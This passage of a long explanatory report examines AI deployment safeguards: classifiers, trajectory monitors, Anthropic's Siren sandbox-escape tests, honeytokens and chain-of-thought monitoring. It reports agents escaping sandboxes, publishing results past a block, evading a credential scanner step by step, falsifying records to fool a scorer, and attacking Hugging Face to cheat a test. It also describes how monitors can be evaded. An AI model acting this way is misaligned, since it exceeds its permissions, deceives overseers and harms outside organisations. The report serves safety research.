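The final version screens with a linear probe instead. As a model writes, it produces many internal numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found that this adds virtually no computation, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. In an example using Google's Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per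 token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With screening adding almost no computation and 5.5 per cent of traffic passed on, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure. Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55 per cent of the weight and the classifier 45 per cent. The combined score works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

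| Version | How it screens | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Prompt and response separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Response together with prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

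Anthropic measured the production version's refusal rate, 0.05 per cent, over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the system ran in the background without blocking anything. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this with the original 0.38 per cent and reports a drop of 87 per cent. If the measurements are comparable, though, most of the drop came before the redesign, since the previous generation in the paper's table already refused only 0.073 per cent. The reduction in computing is clearer. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1 per cent for a model as large as Claude Opus 4, and the percentage would be higher for a smaller model.

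Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design in the same month, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

Anthropic has since changed what its classifiers cover and what happens after a flag. Fable 5 initially had a safeguard that, without telling users, made it less useful for developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Willison. Fable 5 returned to service on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August, the company adjusted the biology classifier to block about 85 per cent less often, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin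 (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. It also makes the stronger model harder to study, and it prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5. Users can turn the switching off, in which case a flag pauses the conversation. To discourage coordinated attacks on the classifiers, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before the model has written anything. It charges only in the three categories where it reports the fewest false alarms, one of which is biology.

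### Watching the whole trajectory

Harm can also build up over many steps that look acceptable one at a time. OpenAI found this while testing a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had told the model to post some results only to Slack, its internal messaging service, but the task's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those. The sandbox should have blocked the upload, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this model found a flaw in the sandbox after about an hour and published the results. In another case, the model got around a credential scanner through a series of steps, none of which the scanner flagged as a violation.

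OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false.

OpenAI already had a monitor for its internal coding agents, but it reviewed their actions only afterward. It covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In an online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter from OpenAI said that several models review every trajectory, including older ones. This monitoring did not cover the research runs behind the Hugging Face attack.

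The company described a broader system on August 18 in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It has several stages:

1. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each further stage. The investigators examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
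3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system bringing up a concern.
4. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Under the last rule, staff should pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false. Had it applied on June 27, the staff who let the ExploitGym run continue would have had to pause it, because they could not have shown that the alarm was false. OpenAI says teams "are expected to" pause, so the decision still depends on people following the rule.

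OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

Monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. This is about 20 times the relative overhead of Anthropic's production classifiers, even though both systems begin with detectors inside the model that need little computing power. The investigators probably account for the difference, because they have to analyse long sequences of actions, whereas a misuse classifier checks for a few kinds of forbidden content. OpenAI has not said how much activity reaches the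 investigators.

Anthropic has found a way to review conversations for misuse with less computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the company adds after each of Claude's responses. It asks Claude to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so this takes only a few more tokens. Since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. However, the model that wrote the response also assesses the conversation, so a user who has manipulated the model may also have influenced its assessment.

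### How much delay each safeguard can tolerate

Self-assessment cannot stop the response it assesses. The difference between preventing an action and detecting it determines how quickly a safeguard has to work.

| Safeguard | Effect | Delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Account check, input classifier | Prevents the model from starting | As long as the user will wait |
| Instructions, training | Make a harmful action less likely | None to consider, as no separate check takes place |
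| Permission prompt, auto mode, auto-review | Prevent the action | As long as the task can wait |
| Inspection of tool output | Warns the agent | As long as the task can wait, if it finishes before the agent reads the text |
| Output classifier | Prevents the rest of the response | A few tokens |
| Trajectory monitor | Detects earlier actions and can prevent later ones | Less than the time the harm takes to develop |
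| Self-assessment | Detects misuse for later review | Until the user's next harmful request, or longer if the aim is to find patterns |

A check that holds an action back can be slow without being unsafe, although users may switch it off if the delay is too long. An output classifier must work faster because the user reads the text as it appears. During tests of the 2025 system, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Sharma and colleagues at first thought that one participant had found a jailbreak that worked on every question, but then traced the result to this error.

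How quickly a trajectory monitor must work depends on the harm. If OpenAI meets both of its 30-minute targets, staff will pause a dangerous run within about an hour of the monitor flagging a concern. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed almost 13 hours to extend their control, so an hour would have left time to interrupt them. But an agent can send a password to a stranger in one request, so preventing that kind of harm requires a check before the action. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents could eventually check actions before they happen if it became fast enough.

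## How much harmful behaviour do deployment safeguards stop?

Developers need examples of harmful actions to measure a safeguard's miss rate, but real ones are rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs in July and found that models had got into real organisations' systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500, according to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*. Developers therefore get most of their figures by tempting models to misbehave, attacking their own products, or replaying old incidents through a new safeguard. None of these methods gives the miss rate in ordinary use, though some come closer than others.

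### Siren

AISI's container tests measured what models can do when told to escape. Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to find out what they do without that instruction, as O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and places something that would help outside the sandbox, such as a password, a file or an imitation internet service. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, the task description neither asks the agent to leave the sandbox nor permits it to use what is outside.

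Siren has 26 sandboxes, including Docker containers, gVisor containers and virtual machines. *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists their weaknesses as wrong settings, logic bugs and publicly known vulnerabilities. Each sandbox runs inside a hardened virtual machine with no internet access, so an agent that escapes its sandbox can't reach real systems. Most scenarios contain a "tempter", such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, which are the same for every model.

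Anthropic records whether the model reached outside its sandbox (or tried to), whether it used what it found, and whether that use was misaligned, meaning that no reasonable reading of the task allowed it. For example, an agent repairing a program reaches outside if it lists the files in a folder beyond its sandbox. If it then logs in to a database with a password from that folder, and nothing in the task could justify this, the use is misaligned.

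The test covered six Claude models, without the safeguards Anthropic puts around its released products. The four newest, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap in a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

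Better training probably explains some of the improvement. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a WIRED interview in which O'Rahilly said Anthropic had added training on this behaviour and it "could be a driving factor". 杨 notes that Anthropic has not fully established the cause. The cause matters because a model trained on situations like Siren's could improve on Siren without improving as much at boundaries that look different.

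### What each measure contributed

O'Rahilly and Kaviani then tested three ways to reduce the behaviour. First, they added a passage to the standing instructions that named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something the model did not have. Second, they gave models a tool for reporting a weakness in the sandbox. Third, they ran auto mode, Claude Code's reviewing classifier, on recorded sessions.

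| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | Models reached outside 68–96% less often |
| Reporting tool | The share of scenarios in which models reached outside fell by 7–33 percentage points |
| Auto mode, in replays | Would have blocked the first command that read or fetched restricted material in 96–100% of misaligned cases |
| All three together | Models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios; misaligned use fell to zero in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 |

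The first two rows use different units. A drop of 7 percentage points from 21 per cent would be a cut of one third, so the reporting tool's smallest effect may have been much smaller than that of the rules. Its largest effect, 33 points, must have come from one of the two older models, because the newer models' rates all started below 33 per cent.

The rules had the most consistent effect. According to 杨, they left a rate of about 2 per cent or lower for each of the four newest models, which means a cut of roughly 90 per cent or more. The 68 per cent figure therefore belongs to an older model too. The rules left so little to remove in the newest models that the other two measures can't have added much, at least on this test.

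The auto mode figure comes from *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026). It is higher than Anthropic's own estimate that auto mode catches 83 per cent of overeager actions. Part of the difference may be that misaligned use in Siren is, by definition, hard to excuse, whereas an overeager action often rests on a borderline reading of what the user wanted. Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, and classifiers tend to do better on the kinds of cases they were tuned to catch.

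The wording of the task mattered more than pressure. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. In five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when the researchers removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked. Developers routinely write such instructions. The models often seem to have treated general authority as permission to cross a boundary that nobody had mentioned, which would also explain why six plain rules helped so much.

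If that reading is right, the rules work by clearing up a misunderstanding, so they would be less effective on a model that understood the boundary and meant to cross it. The rules also have to be accurate, whereas the prompts in Anthropic's own incidents wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access.

The reporting tool gives the model an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the task. OpenAI's agents had no such option in the July incident, and OpenAI discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its account.

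### What an artificial temptation can show

Siren's rates are not estimates of how often agents escape in real use, and Anthropic doesn't present them as such. Every scenario has a weakness and something worth taking. For an ordinary task, the chance of an escape is closer to

P(a usable weakness exists) × P(the agent uses it, given that it exists)

and Siren fixes the first factor at 1. If one real sandbox in 100 had a weakness that the agent could find, and the agent behaved as the newest models did in Siren, it would reach outside in roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tasks. Real tasks would usually offer less reason to leave, which should lower the rate further. On the other hand, companies run agents on far more than 1,700 tasks.

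The comparisons are more reliable than the rates. Every model gets the same fixed scenarios, so a fall in misaligned use from 25.8 to about 1 per cent is hard to attribute to chance. The same is true of the effect of switching a measure on and off. Siren can't be used to compare rules with barriers, because the researchers deliberately weakened every barrier in the study. Its results therefore don't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall". Anthropic says that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

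A model may also realise it is being tested. If it behaves better as a result, the test will understate harmful behaviour. O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest the opposite for Claude, which seems to act more responsibly when it believes a scenario is real. In that case, Siren would overstate the problem. The incidents of summer 2026 give this only mixed support. Anthropic's internal research model stopped once it decided that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and carried on. The bias could also vary between models, which would distort comparisons between them as well as the measured rates.

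### OpenAI's tests after the July incident

OpenAI's agents were running without most of the company's production safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later tried to determine what those safeguards would have done.

OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises involved in the incident. Research models normally get short, generic instructions. In preliminary results, OpenAI found that the rate "can drop" to less than 1 per cent of its previous level with the production Codex harness and its instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and "can drop" suggests that the reduction was smaller in some comparisons.

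A hundredfold drop in the rate measured in a test of single agents is large, but the harm done by thousands of agents could fall by far less or far more. About 700 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. Seven might have been enough to do much of the damage, because a single agent found the 14 working credentials and posted them for the rest. But agents also drew one another in through the message board, which might never have filled up with so few agents willing to misuse the package store.

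OpenAI also ran Codex's auto-review on some recorded trajectories from the incident. The review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Some actions got through, but Codex interrupts an agent after repeated refusals, so it would probably have ended many of these attempts early.

The production classifiers for cybersecurity would also have flagged the agents' work, but this doesn't show whether they can distinguish an attack on a practice target from an attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym asks a model to write working attacks, so a classifier that blocks dangerous hacking should flag an honest solution too.

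OpenAI says the expanded monitoring it put in place after the incident would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the run came eight days after the breach, so the new monitoring would have warned staff over nine days earlier.

### Why hindsight flatters a monitor

OpenAI revised the monitoring after it had studied what the agents did. Its designers knew which behaviour had mattered and could check that the new system caught it. A fairer test would use incidents they had not seen, and there are very few incidents to choose from. Even a monitor that caught all six of the runs in Anthropic's July review would have proved little, since one with a true miss rate of 39 per cent would do that about once in 20 tries:

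(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

Replaying a known attack also doesn't measure false alarms. A system that raised an alert on every run would have caught the Hugging Face attack, but it would have been unusable. To judge the claim, we would need to know how many other alerts the monitor would have raised that week, across tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym alone.

A replay of recorded actions can't show what an agent would do after the reviewer refuses one. In a live run, a refusal might end the attack at its first step, or it might lead a persistent agent to look for a route that the reviewer handles less well. The replay could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much harmful behaviour the reviewer stops.

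Monitoring also depends on how people respond to alerts. On June 27, staff received an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule on pausing addresses that failure, but the replay tested only the monitor and relies on the assumption that the response would have been better the second time.

The claim could still be true. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and an attack that lasts for days gives a monitor many chances to detect it, so a system that read their reasoning would probably have noticed something. The replay supports the conclusion that OpenAI had been monitoring the wrong place, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the monitor would detect the next incident.

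### Attackers who try again

Unlike misbehaving models, human attackers set out to study a safeguard's weaknesses. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1 per cent of the time. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting along the way, the success rate was 5 to 6 per cent.

If each attempt were an independent chance of exactly 0.1 per cent, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be

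1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

which is somewhat above the measured rate. A true single-attempt rate of 0.05 per cent, which also rounds to 0.1, would give about 5 per cent. So sheer repetition can account for the whole increase, and the figures don't show that adapting helped the attacker. What they do show is how little comfort the single-attempt rate offers. Someone who plants instructions on a web page that 10,000 agents read gets about ten successes at 0.1 per cent each without improving the attack at all.

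These averages also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. In the February exercise, a deceived employee passed the planted request to Claude, which carried it out in 24 of 25 trials. A benchmark made up mostly of planted web pages and files could show an attack success rate close to zero even if attacks through deceived employees still usually worked.

There is less public evidence on how well safeguards stop deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, according to AI companies' own analyses, criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyberattacks. Some attackers were therefore getting past safeguards or using models that had none. Nobody knows how much misuse the companies failed to notice, so these analyses can't be used to calculate the share that safeguards miss.

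Bengio and colleagues also judged that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described risk management frameworks as still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. OpenAI's agents have since attacked a real company, largely to cheat on a test, which bears out the worry about loopholes. Benchmarks such as Siren have eased the shortage a little, but Siren covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and its published results cover only one company's models.

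### What a second check adds

Auto mode's 83 per cent catch rate means that 17 of every 100 overeager actions get through. The usual response is to add another safeguard, which helps only to the extent that it catches the actions auto mode misses. That can't be calculated from the two safeguards' separate miss rates, because both may miss the same actions.

Take 1,000 harmful attempts and a first check with a miss rate of 17 per cent. It stops 830 and lets 170 through. Now add a second check that misses 20 per cent of harmful actions when tested alone (an assumed figure). If its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first, it also misses 20 per cent of the remaining 170. It stops 136 of them and 34 get through, which is 3.4 per cent of the original 1,000:

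0.17 × 0.20 = 0.034

But the second check might find the same actions hard. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the last factor can be anything from 0 to 1 in this example, while the second check's overall miss rate stays at 20 per cent.

| How the second check does on the 170 attempts that the first missed | Attempts that get past both | Combined miss rate |
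|---|---|---|
| Catches all of them | 0 | 0% |
| Misses 20% (independent) | 34 | 3.4% |
| Misses half | 85 | 8.5% |
| Misses all of them | 170 | 17% |

In the last row, the second check costs money and time but adds no protection. A developer who measured each check separately and multiplied their miss rates of 17 and 20 per cent would expect a combined miss rate of 3.4 per cent, when the actual rate is 17 per cent.

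Two safeguards that rest on the same assumption are likely to make the same mistakes. In the February exercise, a second classifier that also judged the agent's actions by the user's apparent wishes would very probably have let the planted request through, as the first safeguard did. Cross reports another case from October 2026. Teams of Claude agents, acting as attackers for Anthropic's researchers, produced training datasets of up to 5,000 examples that were meant to corrupt small research models. Production-grade monitors passed the datasets in every run. Monitors that read one example at a time can miss the combined effect of thousands of examples, so a second monitor that worked the same way would have had the same weakness.

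Two copies of the same model, or two models from the same developer, probably share more mistakes than a classifier and a fixed rule about which addresses an agent may contact. This is a reason to mix kinds of safeguard and to test them together on the same attempts. Multiplying two safeguards' miss rates to estimate how often both fail is reasonable only after such a test. It may not be reasonable even then against an intelligent attacker, who will look for cases that both miss.

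Adding people has less effect than one might hope. Suppose that every command auto mode approved went to a person who refused dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's paid testers did (13.6 per cent of the time), and that the mistakes were independent. The combined miss rate would be

0.17 × 0.864 ≈ 0.147

which is only 2.3 percentage points better than auto mode alone, at the price of bringing back all the permission prompts.

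### The cost of false alarms

The calculations so far cover only harmful actions. In real use, nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, so a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. In Anthropic's test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, it would raise about 4,000 false alarms while stopping 83 of the 100 harmful actions, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

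The effect of a second check on these numbers depends on how the developer connects it to the first. The next table assumes that the second check wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions and that the two checks make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
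| Either check can block | 97 | 14,000 | 0.7% |
| Both must agree to block | 66 | 40 | 62% |

Two layers of protection can make a system more or less safe, depending on how they are combined. The 3.4 per cent miss rate is for the second row, where every action has to pass both checks, and it comes with more than three times as many false alarms. In the third row, an action has to pass only one of the two checks, which almost eliminates false alarms but doubles the number of harmful actions that get through. Auto mode's own two steps work roughly like the third row.

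False alarms also vary a great deal in how much disruption they cause. When auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually looks for another way and the user loses a few seconds. A false alarm that summons staff in the middle of the night is more disruptive. If a monitor with auto mode's error rates had judged each of Anthropic's 141,006 cybersecurity runs as a whole, it would have caught about five of the six bad runs and raised some 564 false alarms. If each took the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff to clear an alert, the false alarms would take 282 hours. More than 99 per cent of the alerts would be false, which could wear staff down, as permission prompts wear down users.

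A monitor for rare events therefore needs a very low false alarm rate before it is practical to act on every alert. At the base rate in those runs, a monitor that catches 83 per cent of the bad ones could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 28,000 if half its alerts are to be correct.

### Tripwires

One way to get near such a rate is to watch for something that an agent doing honest work has almost no reason to touch. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) tests this idea. A honeytoken is a decoy, such as a fake password, that a defender leaves where the agent should not go. Whatever the agent reads normally goes back to the model in its next prompt. Anthropic's business customers can have the service check each prompt for the decoy and return an error if it appears, so the model never receives it. The check compares strings of characters and does not judge intent.

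Anthropic tested the method on recorded Siren sessions. Pogorelec reports that 1,294 of the 1,753 sessions contained an escape, and that a honeytoken would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those (93 per cent), missing the other 85. Almost three quarters of the sessions contained an escape, far above the rate for the newest models in the main Siren results.

A honeytoken and a classifier should make relatively few of the same mistakes. A classifier depends on how an action looks, while a honeytoken detects where an agent goes by comparing strings, which a persuasive explanation cannot affect. In the February exercise, a decoy among the employee's credentials might have caught what the model's own defences against the planted request could not.

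A decoy string triggers a block only after the agent has run the command that read it, so the block can't prevent damage from that command. A defender also has to guess where an agent might stray, while Siren's designers knew where they had put the bait. Anthropic warns that a model which delegates work to other agents may see them fail and look for ways around the error. An outsider who learns the decoy string can also insert it into an organisation's prompts, blocking legitimate requests until someone replaces the string.

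## Does step-by-step reasoning make a model easier or harder to keep safe?

Reasoning models often write down what they intend to do before they act, which gives a monitor a chance to intervene first. A honeytoken can reveal that an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't, but not what it was trying to do there. However, the kind of training that produces written reasoning also produces agents that keep working for hours or days after the obvious routes to a goal have failed. The incidents of summer 2026 provide evidence of both effects, sometimes in a single transcript.

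### Why models write down what they intend

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They argue that developers mostly train these models by rewarding the final answer, without rewarding or penalizing the steps that lead to it. A model therefore learns to keep objectionable content out of its answers, but has no direct incentive to keep it out of its chain of thought.

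They give two reasons to expect the important reasoning to appear there. One is that the model has to write out its reasoning to do a hard task. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the Transformer, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an earlier layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. A long enough chain of consecutive steps must therefore pass through the written text, which people can usually understand because the model learned to write from human language.

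The other reason is that models often think aloud out of habit, even when they don't need to. In earlier experiments, some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw. Habit is weaker protection, because further training could change it, but a monitor often has to rely on it alone. For example, an agent needs almost no reasoning to make a failing test pass by deleting the check inside it. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on a hard task, the part of the reasoning that the model writes down could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in its activations.

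They call the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it:

- Much more training on final answers alone could let the reasoning drift away from readable English.
- Training on the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, could teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without acting acceptably.
- Pressure can also arrive indirectly. If developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the cheating that survives is the cheating the monitor missed.
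- New designs might let models reason at length in internal numbers, with no text for anyone to read.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results and take them into account when training and releasing models. If the reasoning becomes harder to read during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. Korbak and colleagues don't ask developers to rule out all training on the reasoning, since some of that training might make models safer.

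The Hugging Face attack a year later fits their argument well. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their actions to fool an automatic scorer. They showed no such interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, though the agents may have picked up the idea from the paper describing the test. Many wrote plainly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few declined to take part, but most carried on. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

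### How faithful is the reasoning now?

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the model's computation, and monitorable if an outsider can use it to detect a particular behaviour. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that chains of thought are not always faithful. Models frequently base an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint, and some keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as Korbak and colleagues would expect.

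*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) shows how researchers measure the two properties. For faithfulness, a second model sees the first model's answer and reasoning on one question, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. The score depends on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. For monitorability, the researchers add something that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that sees only the reasoning has to detect the influence. Its score is

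(share of influenced cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80 per cent of the influenced cases and clears 90 per cent of the others scores 0.72. One that never raises an alarm scores zero, even though it would be right 95 per cent of the time if only one case in 20 involved influence. As the paper's title indicates, training models to reason more efficiently, one of the pressures that worried Korbak and colleagues, doesn't always damage either property.

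*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less demanding approach, in which any capable language model grades the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). But a good grade doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose weights are public. In tests about security vulnerabilities, they found evidence that the models represented the relevant information internally and used it, yet a monitor given the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common category. In tests where the prompt cited an authority in favour of some answer, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, although seven kinds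 of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Research cited in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that models can sometimes evade a monitor that reads their reasoning.

Nobody outside the companies can compare current models with much confidence. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), published in November, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but run and present them differently. Google DeepMind has published research on the subject but doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports. One outside group has evaluated 18 frontier models, so a common test is feasible.

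Even a common test of the reasoning would cover only part of the problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what a developer would have to show before relying entirely on monitoring a model's reasoning to argue that the model is safe. The developer would also need to know which dangerous things the model can do without writing any reasoning.

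### Reasoning effort and persistence

OpenAI reports that agents using an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort" drove the Hugging Face attack. To find out the most its models could do, the company had given agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. Difficulty mattered as well, since 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, which were only 22 per cent of the test. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

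(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but the figures don't show that reasoning for longer made the agents more willing to break rules. A hard task makes an agent reason for longer and also gives it a motive to cheat, so difficulty could cause both. Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to break rules, even if its willingness stays the same. If it has a constant 1 per cent chance of trying to do so each hour, it has a 63 per cent chance of trying at least once in 100 hours. OpenAI set the budgets, which would make that comparison close to an experiment if it set them independently of the tasks. METR's transcripts can't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI selected most of them for contact with the message board, and they include no comparison group of agents that worked just as long without finding it.

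A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. METR notes that the test's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which is more than the 22 per cent that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had reached some of the correct answers in an unintended way.

Anthropic has better evidence on one possible cause, the lack of an acceptable way to give up. Its internal research model began looking beyond its assigned target after the test environment automatically shut that target down. Anthropic replayed the run with a new instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began at the moment the model found the target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. It gave up within ten turns 40 per cent of the time when the replay began later, as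 it was reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real. In the incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the task running.

What a model learned in training also matters. Anthropic built a simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its production models in it. None of them attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained in settings that reward cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that an impossible task isn't enough by itself to produce such an attack, and that what the model has learned to do when it gets stuck makes a large difference. The simulation was much simpler than the real incident, so it doesn't show that the production models would never attack in a real setting.

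### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had already seen persistence cause a safety problem before July, when the long-running internal model got around its sandbox to publish results on GitHub. That model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring and found unwanted behaviour that had not shown up in its pre-deployment tests.

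OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. Pausing the model could stop further leaks but couldn't make that information private again.

The same model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, then got around a credential scanner and tried to recover those solutions from the evaluation's servers. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both openly described what it was doing, so a monitor that read either could have caught it. The scanner could not catch it because it checked only one place for one forbidden thing.

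A simpler example shows why checking actions one at a time can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent may read customer records and may also email an outside contractor. Neither action leaks anything by itself, but an agent that does both can leak the records. A monitor that checks each action separately must either block one of two harmless actions or allow the harmful pair. To do better, it must keep a record of what the agent has already read, and over days of work that means following the whole trajectory.

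While access to the model was paused, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model further and made it easier for users to inspect long sessions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the trajectory monitor and other new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

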